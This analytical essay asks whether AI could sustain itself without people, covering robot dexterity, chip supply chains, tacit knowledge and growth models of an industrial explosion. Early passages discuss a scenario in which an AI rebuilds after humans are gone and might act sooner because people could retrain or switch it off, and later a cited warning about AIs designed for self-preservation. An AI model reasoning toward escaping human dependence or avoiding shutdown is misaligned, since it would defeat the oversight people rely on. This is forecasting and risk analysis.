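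One sceptic objected that the grid would collapse within days or weeks, leaving the AI without power. After realising that the AI in this scenario had its own solar supply, the sceptic agreed that the AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully. Much of the disagreement had come from different assumptions about the AI. The sceptic expected the first very powerful systems to need far more computing power than one chip could supply.

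In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the sort of AI for which the small scenario makes sense. A small team builds a system that goes very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent. Byrnes expects it to use a different design from today's language models and to need extraordinarily little hardware. He thinks a developer might be able to train one on a single consumer graphics card, although that could take many months.

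Whether an AI could run on solar power depends heavily on its size. Five kilowatts of rooftop panels might produce 0.7 kilowatts on average, counting nights and winter, which with batteries would run one powerful graphics card. A server with eight data-centre chips draws about ten kilowatts, or roughly 14 roofs' worth. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.4 million roofs, so an AI that depended on the whole of a large data centre could not survive on rooftop panels. But a modest solar farm could run a few copies of even a large present-day model, which might need several servers. Home panels usually switch off when the grid fails, so they would need rewiring first, which an electrician could do.

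I think the sceptic conceded too soon, because the scenario also assumes that robots can build working robots from scrap. Another participant doubted this, since each new generation might be less reliable and precise than the one before, and the work would wear out the original robots.

AI could sustain itself without people only if each robot, on average, built more than one working replacement before it broke beyond repair. If every robot built 1.1 replacements, a thousand robots would become about 2,600 after ten generations, and a stock of chips that lasted for decades would give them time to learn whatever else they needed to do. At 0.9, about 350 would remain after ten generations, and the number would keep falling however clever the AI was. Nobody has shown that today's robots can build even one replacement without human help.

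If the robots did multiply, the AI would still have to make chips before the old ones ran out. Those who expect it to succeed argue that today's supply chain is more complicated than it needs to be, because companies designed it to make chips cheaply and in huge numbers. Electron-beam lithography, for example, draws a circuit with a beam of electrons instead of printing it with light. It can draw very fine detail with a simpler machine, but it is so slow that chip makers use it mainly to make the masks for printing with light. An AI with no customers to serve could build many of these machines and accept slower production. It would still need pure silicon, light- or electron-sensitive films, etching gases and very clean water. But it would not have to copy every supplier in the existing chain, which makes the task smaller by an unknown amount.

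None of this fully answers AI Impacts' argument, which is mainly about risk. Even if an AI could rebuild from two robots, relying on that might be foolish when it could wait until robots ran the factories. One person who argued that rebuilding is possible agreed that an AI would almost certainly prefer another way. But waiting is also risky, because people might retrain the AI or switch it off. An AI that thought this likely might accept a lower chance of rebuilding successfully.

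*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) proposes a list of 21 technologies that an AI would have to master, in five groups, including self-repair, the supply of spare parts, energy, sensing, learning and cooperation between machines. Yamakawa asked several chatbots to rate the difficulty of each one from 1 (solvable within months or a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). They gave separate ratings for an AI with people beside it, an AI with remote human help, and AIs working alone on Earth or in space.

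Yamakawa concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century from the technology of the time, and that human help could shorten this considerably. The estimate deserves little weight because it comes from the general knowledge of 2024 chatbots, one of which also helped to draw up the list, and because Yamakawa attached year values to the ratings only after an earlier experiment. His comparison of AIs with and without human help is more useful, because he treats progress towards self-sufficiency as something people could speed up or hold back.

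### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An AI that took over a chip factory might have every manual and still not know how to run it, because it would lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experienced workers have not written down. Lee illustrates the importance of this knowledge with a thought experiment. He thinks it quite possible that if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared, while the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remained, the people left would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that one machine needs to avoid a certain fault.

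AI Impacts makes the same point about GPUs. Engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. Lee's case is a severe test because it leaves billions of people with good hands, working power stations and a strong reason to succeed. If they would need decades, an AI would have to learn much faster than them or start with more knowledge.

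Cotra expects both. She first replies that companies will already have trained AI to do the Taiwanese engineer's work, because automating it is profitable. They could use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to good results. The AI would then have the know-how before the engineers left, even if nobody had ever put it into words. Lee also allowed that, by then, some AI might hold all the information the other AIs needed.

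This reply is strongest for expensive, frequent tasks in large factories. It is weaker for a fault that occurs once in five years, or for a small supplier where only the oldest employee understands a furnace, because nobody would have collected much training data on either. Companies also guard their methods, so a model that TSMC trained on its own machines might contain no information about how ASML builds them.

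Cotra's second reply is that a sufficiently general AI could fill these gaps by reading the textbooks, doing a new task badly at first, and improving by trial and error. A surprise would then delay it without being fatal. People learned to make chips this way over several decades, and an AI could need fewer attempts if it drew better lessons from each one.

But an AI that thinks faster would still have to wait for wafers to be processed. An advanced chip takes around three months to pass through a factory, so an AI that waited for each finished batch before starting the next could complete only about 40 rounds in ten years. It could save time by running many experiments side by side and testing a few steps at a time, as engineers already do. How much time depends on the fault, since some faults show up as soon as a machine finishes its step, while others appear only after a chip has been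 in use for months.

Lee said he didn't know enough about the semiconductor industry to have a strong view, and Cotra's replies describe abilities she expects AI to gain. The case would be easier to judge if a company let an AI set up a production line that its engineers already understood, and compared how many attempts the AI and the engineers needed.

### Counting the people

Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. If the number is 40 million, that is about half of one per cent of the world's population. Almost everyone else could stop working without directly affecting AI, although the 40 million might not manage for long without them. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra suggested starting the count she wants with how automated TSMC and the power supply are.

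Anyone making a proper count would have to decide whom to include. In the same conversation, Collier said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. For example, a power station with 200 workers might sell 2 per cent of its electricity to data centres. In proportion to sales, AI would use the labour of four people. But four people can't run the station, so the data centres would lose their supply if the other 196 left.

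Counting by share of output therefore measures how much work AI uses, which is what an economist would want to know, but it greatly understates how many people AI depends on. Cotra also asked how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. That is closer to her definition of self-sufficiency, but the answer depends on the period considered. Most people could die tonight and a data centre would still be running in the morning. Over a year, it would need the farmers who feed the crews that maintain the power lines. Over 40 years, it would need somebody to train the next generation of engineers, unless machines had taken over the engineers' work by then.

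The total also doesn't show how much harder some people are to replace than others. A labourer who loads quartz is fairly easy to replace, but the few people who know how to repair a particular lithography machine are not. A useful count would record each group's size and how long replacing the group would take.

Yamakawa argues that as long as AI can't sustain itself, people can trade their physical abilities for a relationship that benefits both sides, and that they may deliberately delay AI's independence to keep this advantage. He warns that the delay could cause conflict with AI systems designed for self-preservation. The advantage would belong first to workers who couldn't be replaced quickly, and they might use it for everyone's benefit or only for their own.

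Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AI has become self-sufficient. In the Planned Obsolescence post that defines the term, she imagines AI doing most of the research and robots doing much of the physical work, while people still do odd tasks throughout the stack. Job titles and payrolls wouldn't show whether those people were essential. A company could test this at one factory by keeping its staff outside for a month and recording each time it had to let somebody back in.

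## Robots: dexterity, repair and numbers

A factory that kept its staff outside for a month would need machines to do their manual work. Manufacturers already ship tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but few of these robots do such work. Cotra asks whether this is because they have bad bodies or bad brains. The answer affects both her ten-year forecast and Lee's fifty-year one, because a software update can improve every robot at once, while somebody has to design, test and build a better body.

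### Software or bodies

Cotra leans towards the view that software is what holds robots back, as she thinks it did self-driving cars. If she is right, each year's production adds to the number of robots an AI could operate once the software is good enough. She thinks it matters that researchers have begun training robots by imitation, where software learns to copy a person's movements, and by reinforcement learning. She also mentions Google DeepMind's videos of robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings, but the company chose which videos to release, so they don't show how often the robots failed.

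Lee thinks robot bodies fall short of human ones in dexterity and durability. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and no robot hand has the touch sensors or fine control of a human one. Robots also wear out, while human bodies can work for decades. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee illustrated the problem with a hypothetical prototype that cost a million dollars, ran for an hour or two on its battery and needed repairs after a few days.

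One way to separate the two explanations is to let a person control the robot remotely. If the robot can then do the job, its body is good enough and the software is at fault. According to the roboticist Benjie Holson, the operator usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists, has no sense of touch, and can do little more with the hand than open and close it. From watching videos, he guesses that such robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel. Companies train their software on recordings of these sessions, which contain little information about force or touch, so better software may first require better hands.

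### Learning to use a hand

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, argues that more of the current kind of training data won't give robots skilled hands. Humanoid companies hope to repeat the success of systems that learned to transcribe speech, label photographs and write by training on huge numbers of examples. Brooks replies that engineers had first put those examples into a suitable form. Speech systems, for instance, usually cut a recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. These methods grew out of work on telephones, where engineers had to learn which parts of a sound listeners need. Nobody has done the same for touch, which engineers don't yet know how to record, send and play back.

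A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

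Tesla and Figure, two American humanoid makers, nevertheless rely mainly on video. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. The cameras record where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Brooks thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has a stake in this, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors keep asking why it doesn't build humanoids.

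The match videos do not fully support the claim in his title. The woman did light the match, even though her fingertips were numb and she had not practised working without feeling in them. Slow robots might be enough for a self-sufficient AI population, because a robot working at a third of human speed for 24 hours would get as much done as a person in an eight-hour shift. When a reader made a similar point about speed, Brooks replied that he doubted the robots would learn the tasks at all with current methods.

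Other sensors might also replace human touch, a possibility Collier raised in the Asterisk conversation. A camera can't do everything an eye does, so engineers gave self-driving cars radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. One of Brooks's readers suggested ultrasound and accelerometers, and said they had once built a model that estimated a person's wrist and arm movements from computer-mouse data alone. Brooks answered that he was arguing only against training with ordinary cameras, not against any of those solutions. This makes his claim much narrower, because it might not apply to a company that chose better sensors. He praises an MIT group for trying to collect better data. Its volunteers wear a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies their finger movements and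 records what it touches, while they feel some of the forces on its joints.

Another reader pointed out that language models mastered language from text alone, which sceptics had thought impossible because words refer to things outside the text. Robots might similarly learn to use their hands from video, though the reader noted that language models had the whole internet to learn from and no comparable collection of data exists for dexterity.

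Substitute sensors would not make robot hands more durable, and Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. Most robots still use suction cups or two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. On this point Lee's case is stronger than Cotra's, because a more intelligent controller will not stop a finger joint from wearing out, though a clever enough AI might design a better joint.

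### Tests and paid work

In September 2025, Holson published a list of household tasks for humanoids, each worth a bronze, silver or gold medal depending on its difficulty. Examples in IEEE Spectrum's *Humanoid robot olympics* include rolling up matched socks for bronze, using a dog-waste bag for silver and peeling an orange without tools for gold. Holson wasn't sure most robot hands could make the sliding movement that opens the bag. Robots beat his test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, though he had thought home robots were 15 years away.

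Physical Intelligence, a start-up that makes general-purpose software for controlling robots, took up the challenge, which included spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and putting a key in a lock. Brooks had used Holson's list to show how far robots were from human dexterity, so this quick progress counts against his timetable. It is better evidence than most demonstrations because an outsider set the tasks, but the company ran the test itself and first gave its model extra training on them. The result supports Cotra's view that robots can learn difficult new jobs quickly. It doesn't show that a robot could cope with a job it had never seen, such as repairing a strange fault in a chip factory with nobody there to demonstrate.

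Robot developers may soon face more outside tests. The newsletter post *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* mentions plans with NIST, the American standards agency, to hold a range of challenges for humanoid robots at a conference in December 2026.

Physical Intelligence has also tried its software in paid work. According to company figures reported in RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a robot at a laundry worked without help 92 per cent of the time, and another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. At that rate of autonomy, the laundry robot would need about 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift. That might be acceptable for a laundry, but ten million such robots would need 800,000 people helping them at any given moment. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence reports that the newest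 model improved success rates and left its "remote intervention team", which it still needs, less tired.

AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, makes the stronger claim, in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), that its robots tell good products from faulty ones in a factory with a 100 per cent success rate. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies took one or two weeks. If that is accurate, copying a robot's job is much faster than training a new worker in many trades. But a perfect score means little without the number of products inspected, and checking products is easier than mending the machine that makes them. AgiBot also plans to move into chip packaging and testing, the last stage of chipmaking.

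Toyota has had seven humanoids from the American company Agility Robotics at its plant in Woodstock, Ontario, since April, according to Világgazdaság's *400 ezer új kolléga érkezik a Toyotához, egyikük sem kér fizetést* (2026). Such small numbers are typical of factory trials. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research and producing training data, about 19 per cent for guiding and serving visitors, 13 per cent for manufacturing and 5 per cent for warehouses. Manufacturing and warehouses together received roughly 4,000 robots. Counterpoint gives no separate figure for chip plants or data centres.

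TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a very different breakdown for the same six months, with over 70 per cent of robots in industrial and commercial use. "Commercial" may include shop assistants and guides, but Counterpoint's figures for service, manufacturing and warehouses still total only 37 per cent. Later news supports Counterpoint's breakdown. Its third-quarter figures, reported in IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), show that visitor services accounted for most of the growth. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, while factories and warehouses were mostly still testing whether humanoids were useful.

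Shipment figures also don't show how many robots still work a year later. To judge that, a buyer would need to know how long a robot runs between failures and what each repair costs, and these announcements give neither. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot says that building a prototype, designing a robot for mass production and maintaining it for years are "entirely separate challenges".

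### From a working prototype to wide use

Lee's two favourite cases, Starship's delivery robots and Waymo's taxis, illustrate this gap, since both spread slowly even after they worked. Brooks reports that, when he wrote, every company running cars with nobody in the driver's seat also had people monitoring them remotely and occasionally sending instructions, except Tesla, which kept a safety operator in the front passenger seat. (A reader replied that Tesla had remote operators as well.) The term "self-driving" had come to include cars that sometimes needed human help. Robots could likewise become common while still relying on remote workers when they get stuck.

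The comparison with cars may be too pessimistic, because a car on a public road has to get almost everything right the first time, while a robot that drops a sock can pick it up and try again. If a robot succeeds in 99 per cent of attempts and its failures are independent, a second try raises its success rate to 99.99 per cent. But assuming independence is optimistic, because a robot that can't feel that a screw is stripped will fail the second time for the same reason as the first. A second try also can't save a wafer that the robot has dropped and ruined.

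Factories can also put robots behind a fence. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. A robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and its legs carry dangerous energy when it falls. A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics replied that companies already separate humanoids from their staff, and that robots safe enough to work outside enclosures could arrive in about two years. Fences make it slower to replace one worker in a busy team, but they would matter much less in a plant designed for robots alone.

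In another respect, the comparison may be too optimistic. Waymo added sensors and computers to cars, which manufacturers already knew how to build by the million and mechanics already knew how to repair. Starship's robot is a box on wheels. Humanoids have far more joints that can wear out than either, and hardly anybody repairs them for a living.

### How many robots, and how soon

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extend the trend in robot production until there were enough robots, if everyone agreed that a robot was as capable as a human body and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall quite predictably once mass production begins, but said the forecast would mean little if the robots kept breaking.

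If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year, they will have made 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) robots after n years.

That starting value is already out of date. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, and had forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year. The table uses 50,000 as the new first-year figure. In the last two rows, each robot works for one week and nobody repairs it, so the numbers are for robots working at one time, not all those ever made.

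| Growth in output | Robots made in first year | Years to 100 million | Years to one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles yearly | 10,000 | 13 | 17 |
| Doubles yearly | 50,000 | 11 | 14 |
| Triples yearly | 10,000 | 9 | 11 |
| Triples yearly | 50,000 | 8 | 10 |
| Doubles yearly, robots last a week | 10,000 | 20 | 23 |
| Doubles yearly, robots last a week | 50,000 | 18 | 21 |

Starting with five times as many robots saves only about two years if output doubles every year. The growth rate matters more, and it is hard to predict. Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the total for that year, and the firm forecasts about three times as many for 2026. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) expects shipments to grow by nearly 95 per cent a year, to more than 510,000 in 2030. The research firm Omdia expects slower growth, of about 70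 per cent a year. Its forecast, reported in Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AgiBot took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026), is for output to rise from about 13,000 robots in 2025 to nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035. At that steady rate, the world would have made only about six million humanoids by the end of 2035, compared with 51 million if output doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026.

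Companies' own targets deserve less trust than any of these. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. By Counterpoint's figures, it had shipped about 14,000 by the end of September, so it would have to ship more than 25,000 in the last three months to reach the low end of that range.

The count also depends on which robots it includes. Many of today's humanoids are small machines for laboratories and stage shows. If 18 per cent of the year's 50,000 go to factories and warehouses, the same share as in the first half, the first-year figure is 9,000, and the wait for 100 million goes back to about 13 years. Lee would start counting later still, from the first prototype with all the abilities of a human body. He allows 10 to 20 years from that point, not far from what doubling gives. The two forecasters therefore disagree more about whether the expansion has begun than about how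 fast factories can expand.

Durability matters less than one might expect while output is doubling, because most of the robots are new. If each robot lasted five years, the fleet would reach 100 million only a few weeks later than if they lasted forever. A lifespan of one year would delay it by one year, a lifespan of one month by about four years, and a lifespan of one week by six or seven years.

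Robots that lasted only a week would be ruinously expensive to keep in service, though. IDC's figures in CGTN (2026), about 18,000 humanoids and $440 million in revenue for 2025, give an average price of roughly $24,000. At that price, 100 million robots would cost $2.4 trillion, which the world could afford over a decade or more. But replacing each of them every week would mean buying 5.2 billion a year for about $125 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. Mass production should lower the price and factories could reuse parts, but this expense is why Lee says nobody would buy such a robot. His example was a robot that had to return to the factory every week because an elbow motor had worn out. Keeping robots in service would cost far less if they could replace each other's elbows.

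### Fewer robots, and simpler ones

An AI population might not need 100 million robots. If 30 million people working 40 hours a week sustain today's AI (Cotra guesses tens of millions), ten million robots could replace them by working 120 hours a week at the same speed. Annual production that started at 50,000 and doubled every year would reach that total during 2033. Some of the 30 million work at desks, and software could replace them without robots. But if the robots worked at a third of human speed, they would lose the advantage of longer hours. They would also have to repair each other, and Lee would add that a robot in a Chilean mine can't do a job in Ohio.

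Most of the work might go to machines that look nothing like people. Toyota thinks it could need about 400,000 new robots from 2028, at a cost of around a trillion yen ($6.4 billion) a year. Most would be ordinary industrial machines, many replacing old equipment, and Toyota has not approved a budget, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), which cites Reuters for the cost. However, several outlets described all the robots as humanoids, including Ekonomim in *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*. La Opinión puts 2025 sales of humanoids for industry and professional services at about 7,000.

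Toyota's plans fit Lee's argument that a simpler robot is usually cheaper and lasts longer. Its experimental robot ELEY has wheels and two-fingered grippers. Ekonomim reports that ELEY learned to fold T-shirts almost without mistakes after 1,500 repetitions in two weeks, though this was the company's own test of one task. Brooks expects that within 15 years most "humanoids" will also have wheels instead of feet, grippers or suction cups instead of hands, and perhaps three arms or extra eyes pointed at the ground.

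Businesses can also change the work to suit the robot. Brooks points out that soft shipping packages and suction-cup grippers developed together, and that suction is now the quickest way to pick up those packages. A mine or chip factory built for machines could avoid many tasks that need human hands.

The case for humanoids is strongest in places that nobody has redesigned for robots. Figure's chief executive says the choice is between millions of kinds of robot for particular tasks and one kind that can do them all. Hyundai evidently sees a market, since it may build as many as 30,000 of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoids in 2028. Specialised machines also can't repair themselves, so when one breaks, something else has to reach inside, find the worn part and replace it. A few million general-purpose robots might be enough for that work, but they would need more dexterous hands than any other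 robots.

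## How fast a machine economy could grow

Closure is the engineering term for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing industrial system can make for itself. To replace a robot's worn elbow without outside supplies, for example, the system must make the motor inside the new elbow, and before that the magnets, the copper wire and the machine that winds the wire. A group of factories with full closure could keep growing as long as it had ore and energy, but with anything less, it can grow only as fast as others supply the missing items.

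### A factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team in California designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" that would expand, using only lunar materials, until it could produce everything it contained, from mining and refining to manufacturing and assembly. It could then make space probes, planetary landers and more seeds for other worlds.

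The NASA team built on an idea from John von Neumann, who had imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts. The machine reads an instruction tape, picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, and joins it to the previous one. When it has finished a duplicate of itself, it copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on. This works only because the sea supplies the parts. The team gave an extreme case of this reliance on supplied parts, a robot that reproduces by putting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

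The team proposed to work towards full closure in four steps. A robot arm would first assemble a copy of itself from parts that people supplied, and the copy would have to do the same. The arm would then assemble other useful products. Next it would receive only metal bars and sheets, and finally only ore and soil. The third step is much harder than the first two, because a robot that has to cut its own gears needs a gear-cutting machine and has to make that machine's parts too. In the procedure Freitas and Gilbreath describe for finding such gaps, engineers list what the factory contains, add equipment for whatever it can't make, and check the new equipment in the same way.

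Most of a factory's weight is in beams, casings, pipes and other parts that can be made from a few metals with ordinary machine tools. The last few per cent includes chips, sensors and precision bearings. Making a good bearing requires a very accurate grinder and instruments that can detect tiny errors, while making a chip that weighs a few grams requires clean rooms, ultra-pure chemicals and a lithography machine with its own long list of suppliers. A lunar factory would do better to import these parts from Earth at first. Engineers call them "vitamins", because a body needs vitamins only in small amounts but can't make them.

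Closure by weight can therefore be misleading, because a factory that can't make even one necessary part can't reproduce alone. Suppose a factory made 96 per cent of each 100-ton copy of itself and imported the other four tons. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and the next doubling would need 4,096 tons of imports. If the shipments stopped, the factories could go on producing casings and pipes, but they couldn't complete a working copy. Carmakers had this problem in 2021, when a chip shortage left them with car parks full of nearly finished vehicles.

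A self-reproducing factory must also produce enough of each material to supply its own growth, a requirement Freitas (1981) discussed as quantitative closure. *Self-replicating systems*, by the NASA engineers von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), outlined a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate self-replicating machines, but nobody has built a factory that reproduces itself from raw materials.

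The world economy already has full closure, because it imports nothing from other planets, but it relies on human labour. Recent forecasts of machine growth start from this economy and estimate what would happen if machines did the labour. This avoids having to fit all of industry into 100 tons, but it requires assuming that machines could do every job needed to make the vitamins.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

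Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for the accelerating growth that would follow if robots and automated factories built more of themselves. Their paper *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought labels a rough note, divides this growth into three stages. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start later and go more slowly than rapid progress in AI research, because a trained AI can run as millions of copies at once, while the first millions of robots would take years to build.

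**AI-directed human labour.** In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI watches through cameras and microphones and tells them how to do it better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the increase in output by multiplying three gains. Bringing most workers close to the level of the best ones would double output. Running every firm as well as the top firms would triple it. Moving office workers into manual jobs, once AI had taken over their office work, would double it again. Together, these gains would raise output twelvefold, which they round to about tenfold.

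This gain would happen only once, and the estimate is probably too high. The three factors overlap, since top firms may do well partly because they employ the best workers. Ten times as much output would also need far more ore, electricity and machinery. Better-run firms may matter much less than the note assumes. A later analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, reports that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more from its inputs than the average plant. It assumes that better management and similar changes could close only a third of that gap, which would raise output by roughly 15 per cent.

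In the second stage, called autonomous robot factories, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take under full automation.

One estimate compares the value of factories' output with the value of the factories themselves. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce the value of their own plant. Wages make up perhaps half the cost of making new equipment, but Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to be cheaper than workers and to more than make up for that cost by working day and night. They also think AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and they estimate that it would be about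 a year or less.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker can use existing factories, and robots that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks. Allowing for the new factories raises the estimate to one to two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers might halve that.

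The main text of the note gives a first doubling time of about one year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". The longer figure fits the historical evidence better. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high, but these industries could buy inputs from a far larger economy, as solar companies did with glass, steel and electricity. An economy in which everything had to double together would not have that outside help.

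Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper, because a factory that could make twice as many robots with the same effort would double its growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how soon this would happen using experience curves, which relate an industry's costs to its total production to date. Costs have halved after two to ten doublings of that total for energy technologies, about three for the economy as a whole, and a fifth of a doubling for computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

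Suppose the first doubling of output takes a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. Output would become infinite after six years. Something must stop the process before then, so the formula doesn't determine how fast growth would eventually become.

**Nanotechnology.** In the third stage, very small machines would build a wide range of larger things. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the limit on growth at this stage. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their weight to absorb material through. Some bacteria double in number within hours, fruit flies within days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

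Living things show that such speeds are physically possible, but they don't have to do everything an industrial economy does. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, as *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* points out, yet they can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold up a large structure. Machines could also gain some speed without nanotechnology. An engineer who commented on *Part 3* calculated that shrinking everything in a self-copying machine shop to a fifth of its size would cut its doubling time to about five weeks. The small shop could then build larger machines when needed. He noted that ovens and electric motors don't scale down as well.

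### Growth with one kind of capital

The first method above can be written as a formula. Let K be the value of all the machines and buildings in an economy and Y its yearly output. If it reinvests a share s of that output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, the capital grows at the rate

g = s × (Y/K) − δ

and doubles in about 0.693/g years.

Suppose yearly output is 0.5 of capital and 10 per cent of the capital wears out each year. If the economy reinvests everything, it grows at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. If it reinvests half, it grows at 0.15 and doubles in about 4.6 years. If it reinvests a fifth, it only replaces what wears out and doesn't grow.

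Rich countries today are close to this last case, since they consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace what wears out. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, attributes this to a shortage of people. He argues that nobody builds a second factory when there are no workers to staff it. If factories could make the workers too, it would be profitable to reinvest much more.

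The formula treats steel mills, lorries and chip factories as one quantity. But an economy can't turn lorries into steel, so its growth also depends on whether each industry gets enough inputs from the others.

### Growth with hundreds of industries

Binder uses input–output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. They show, for example, how much electricity and ore it takes to produce a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables show how much machinery and building space each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of per cent. The American government still compiles the tables.

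From these tables, Binder gets two grids of numbers, or matrices. A gives the inputs that each industry uses up per dollar of output, including replacements for worn-out equipment. B gives the capital it must have in place for each dollar of yearly output. If x lists the output of every industry, all of them grow at the same rate g, and nobody consumes anything, then

x = Ax + gBx

Output on the left has two uses on the right. Some replaces what production used up, and the rest becomes new capital. Rearranging gives

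(I − A)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of outputs unchanged. The term (I − A)⁻¹ adds up the whole supply chain, including the steel in a machine, the ore in the steel, the fuel that dug the ore, and so on. A number that satisfies an equation of this kind is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The fastest steady growth rate is the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue of (I − A)⁻¹B, and x is then the mix of industries that can sustain it.

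A two-industry example shows where the number comes from. Suppose that producing $1 of machines a year takes $1 of existing machines and 50 cents of steel, and that producing the steel takes another $1 of machines, for a total of $2 of machines. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the matrix gives an eigenvalue of 2.5, so the growth rate is 1/2.5, or 0.4 a year, the same as in the one-sector case. Leaving out the machines used to produce steel would give 0.9. Davidson and Hadshar's first method has a milder version of this error, because it includes the capital in factories but not in the mines and power stations that supply them.

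Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* applies the calculation to 398 American industries, using 2017 data. It replaces human labour with two added industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. Each robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it runs almost continuously. The table gives growth rates for different working hours. "Emergency" hours are roughly the hours American factories say they could run in a national emergency.

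| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's working hours, before delays and costlier mining | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Emergency hours, before delays and costlier mining | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Emergency hours, with delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Factories never stop, with delays and costlier mining | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency hours, with delays, costlier mining and consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
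| Factories never stop, with delays, costlier mining and consumption | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

Binder's summary figure, a doubling roughly every year, is therefore the maximum growth rate for an economy that reinvests all its surplus. He also gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That is much faster than the one-sector example with half reinvestment, where people consumed half of all output. Halving reinvestment roughly doubles Binder's doubling time, which suggests that people in his economy consume only half of what is left after the economy replaces its worn-out equipment.

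The cost of robots makes little difference. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would double in just over two years at today's working hours. This bears on the dispute between Cotra and Lee because it means expensive robots could still support rapid growth as long as they could do the work, though the result doesn't cover robots that break every week.

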